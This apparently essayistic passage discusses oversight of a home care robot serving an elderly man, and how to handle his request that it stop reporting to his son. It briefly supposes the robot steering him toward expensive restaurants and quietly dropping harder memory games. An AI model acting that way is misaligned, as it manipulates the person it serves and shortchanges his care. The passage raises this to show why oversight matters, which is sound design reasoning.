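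Oversight can also protect the user's autonomy. Bob might notice from occasional summaries that Robin has begun steering his father, Abe, towards expensive restaurants, or that it no longer offers him the harder memory games. Bob wouldn't need to approve Abe's meals or read his conversations.

The conflict is sharpest when Abe tells Robin to stop reporting to Bob. Obeying would remove a safeguard, but refusing would leave Abe with a robot in his home that informs on him against his wishes. Robin should obey when the reports are about football or pizza. For the tablets, Abe and Bob could agree beforehand that Abe may end the reports at any time, and that Robin will then tell Bob only that they have ended. Bob can then ring his father, who can decide how much to tell him.
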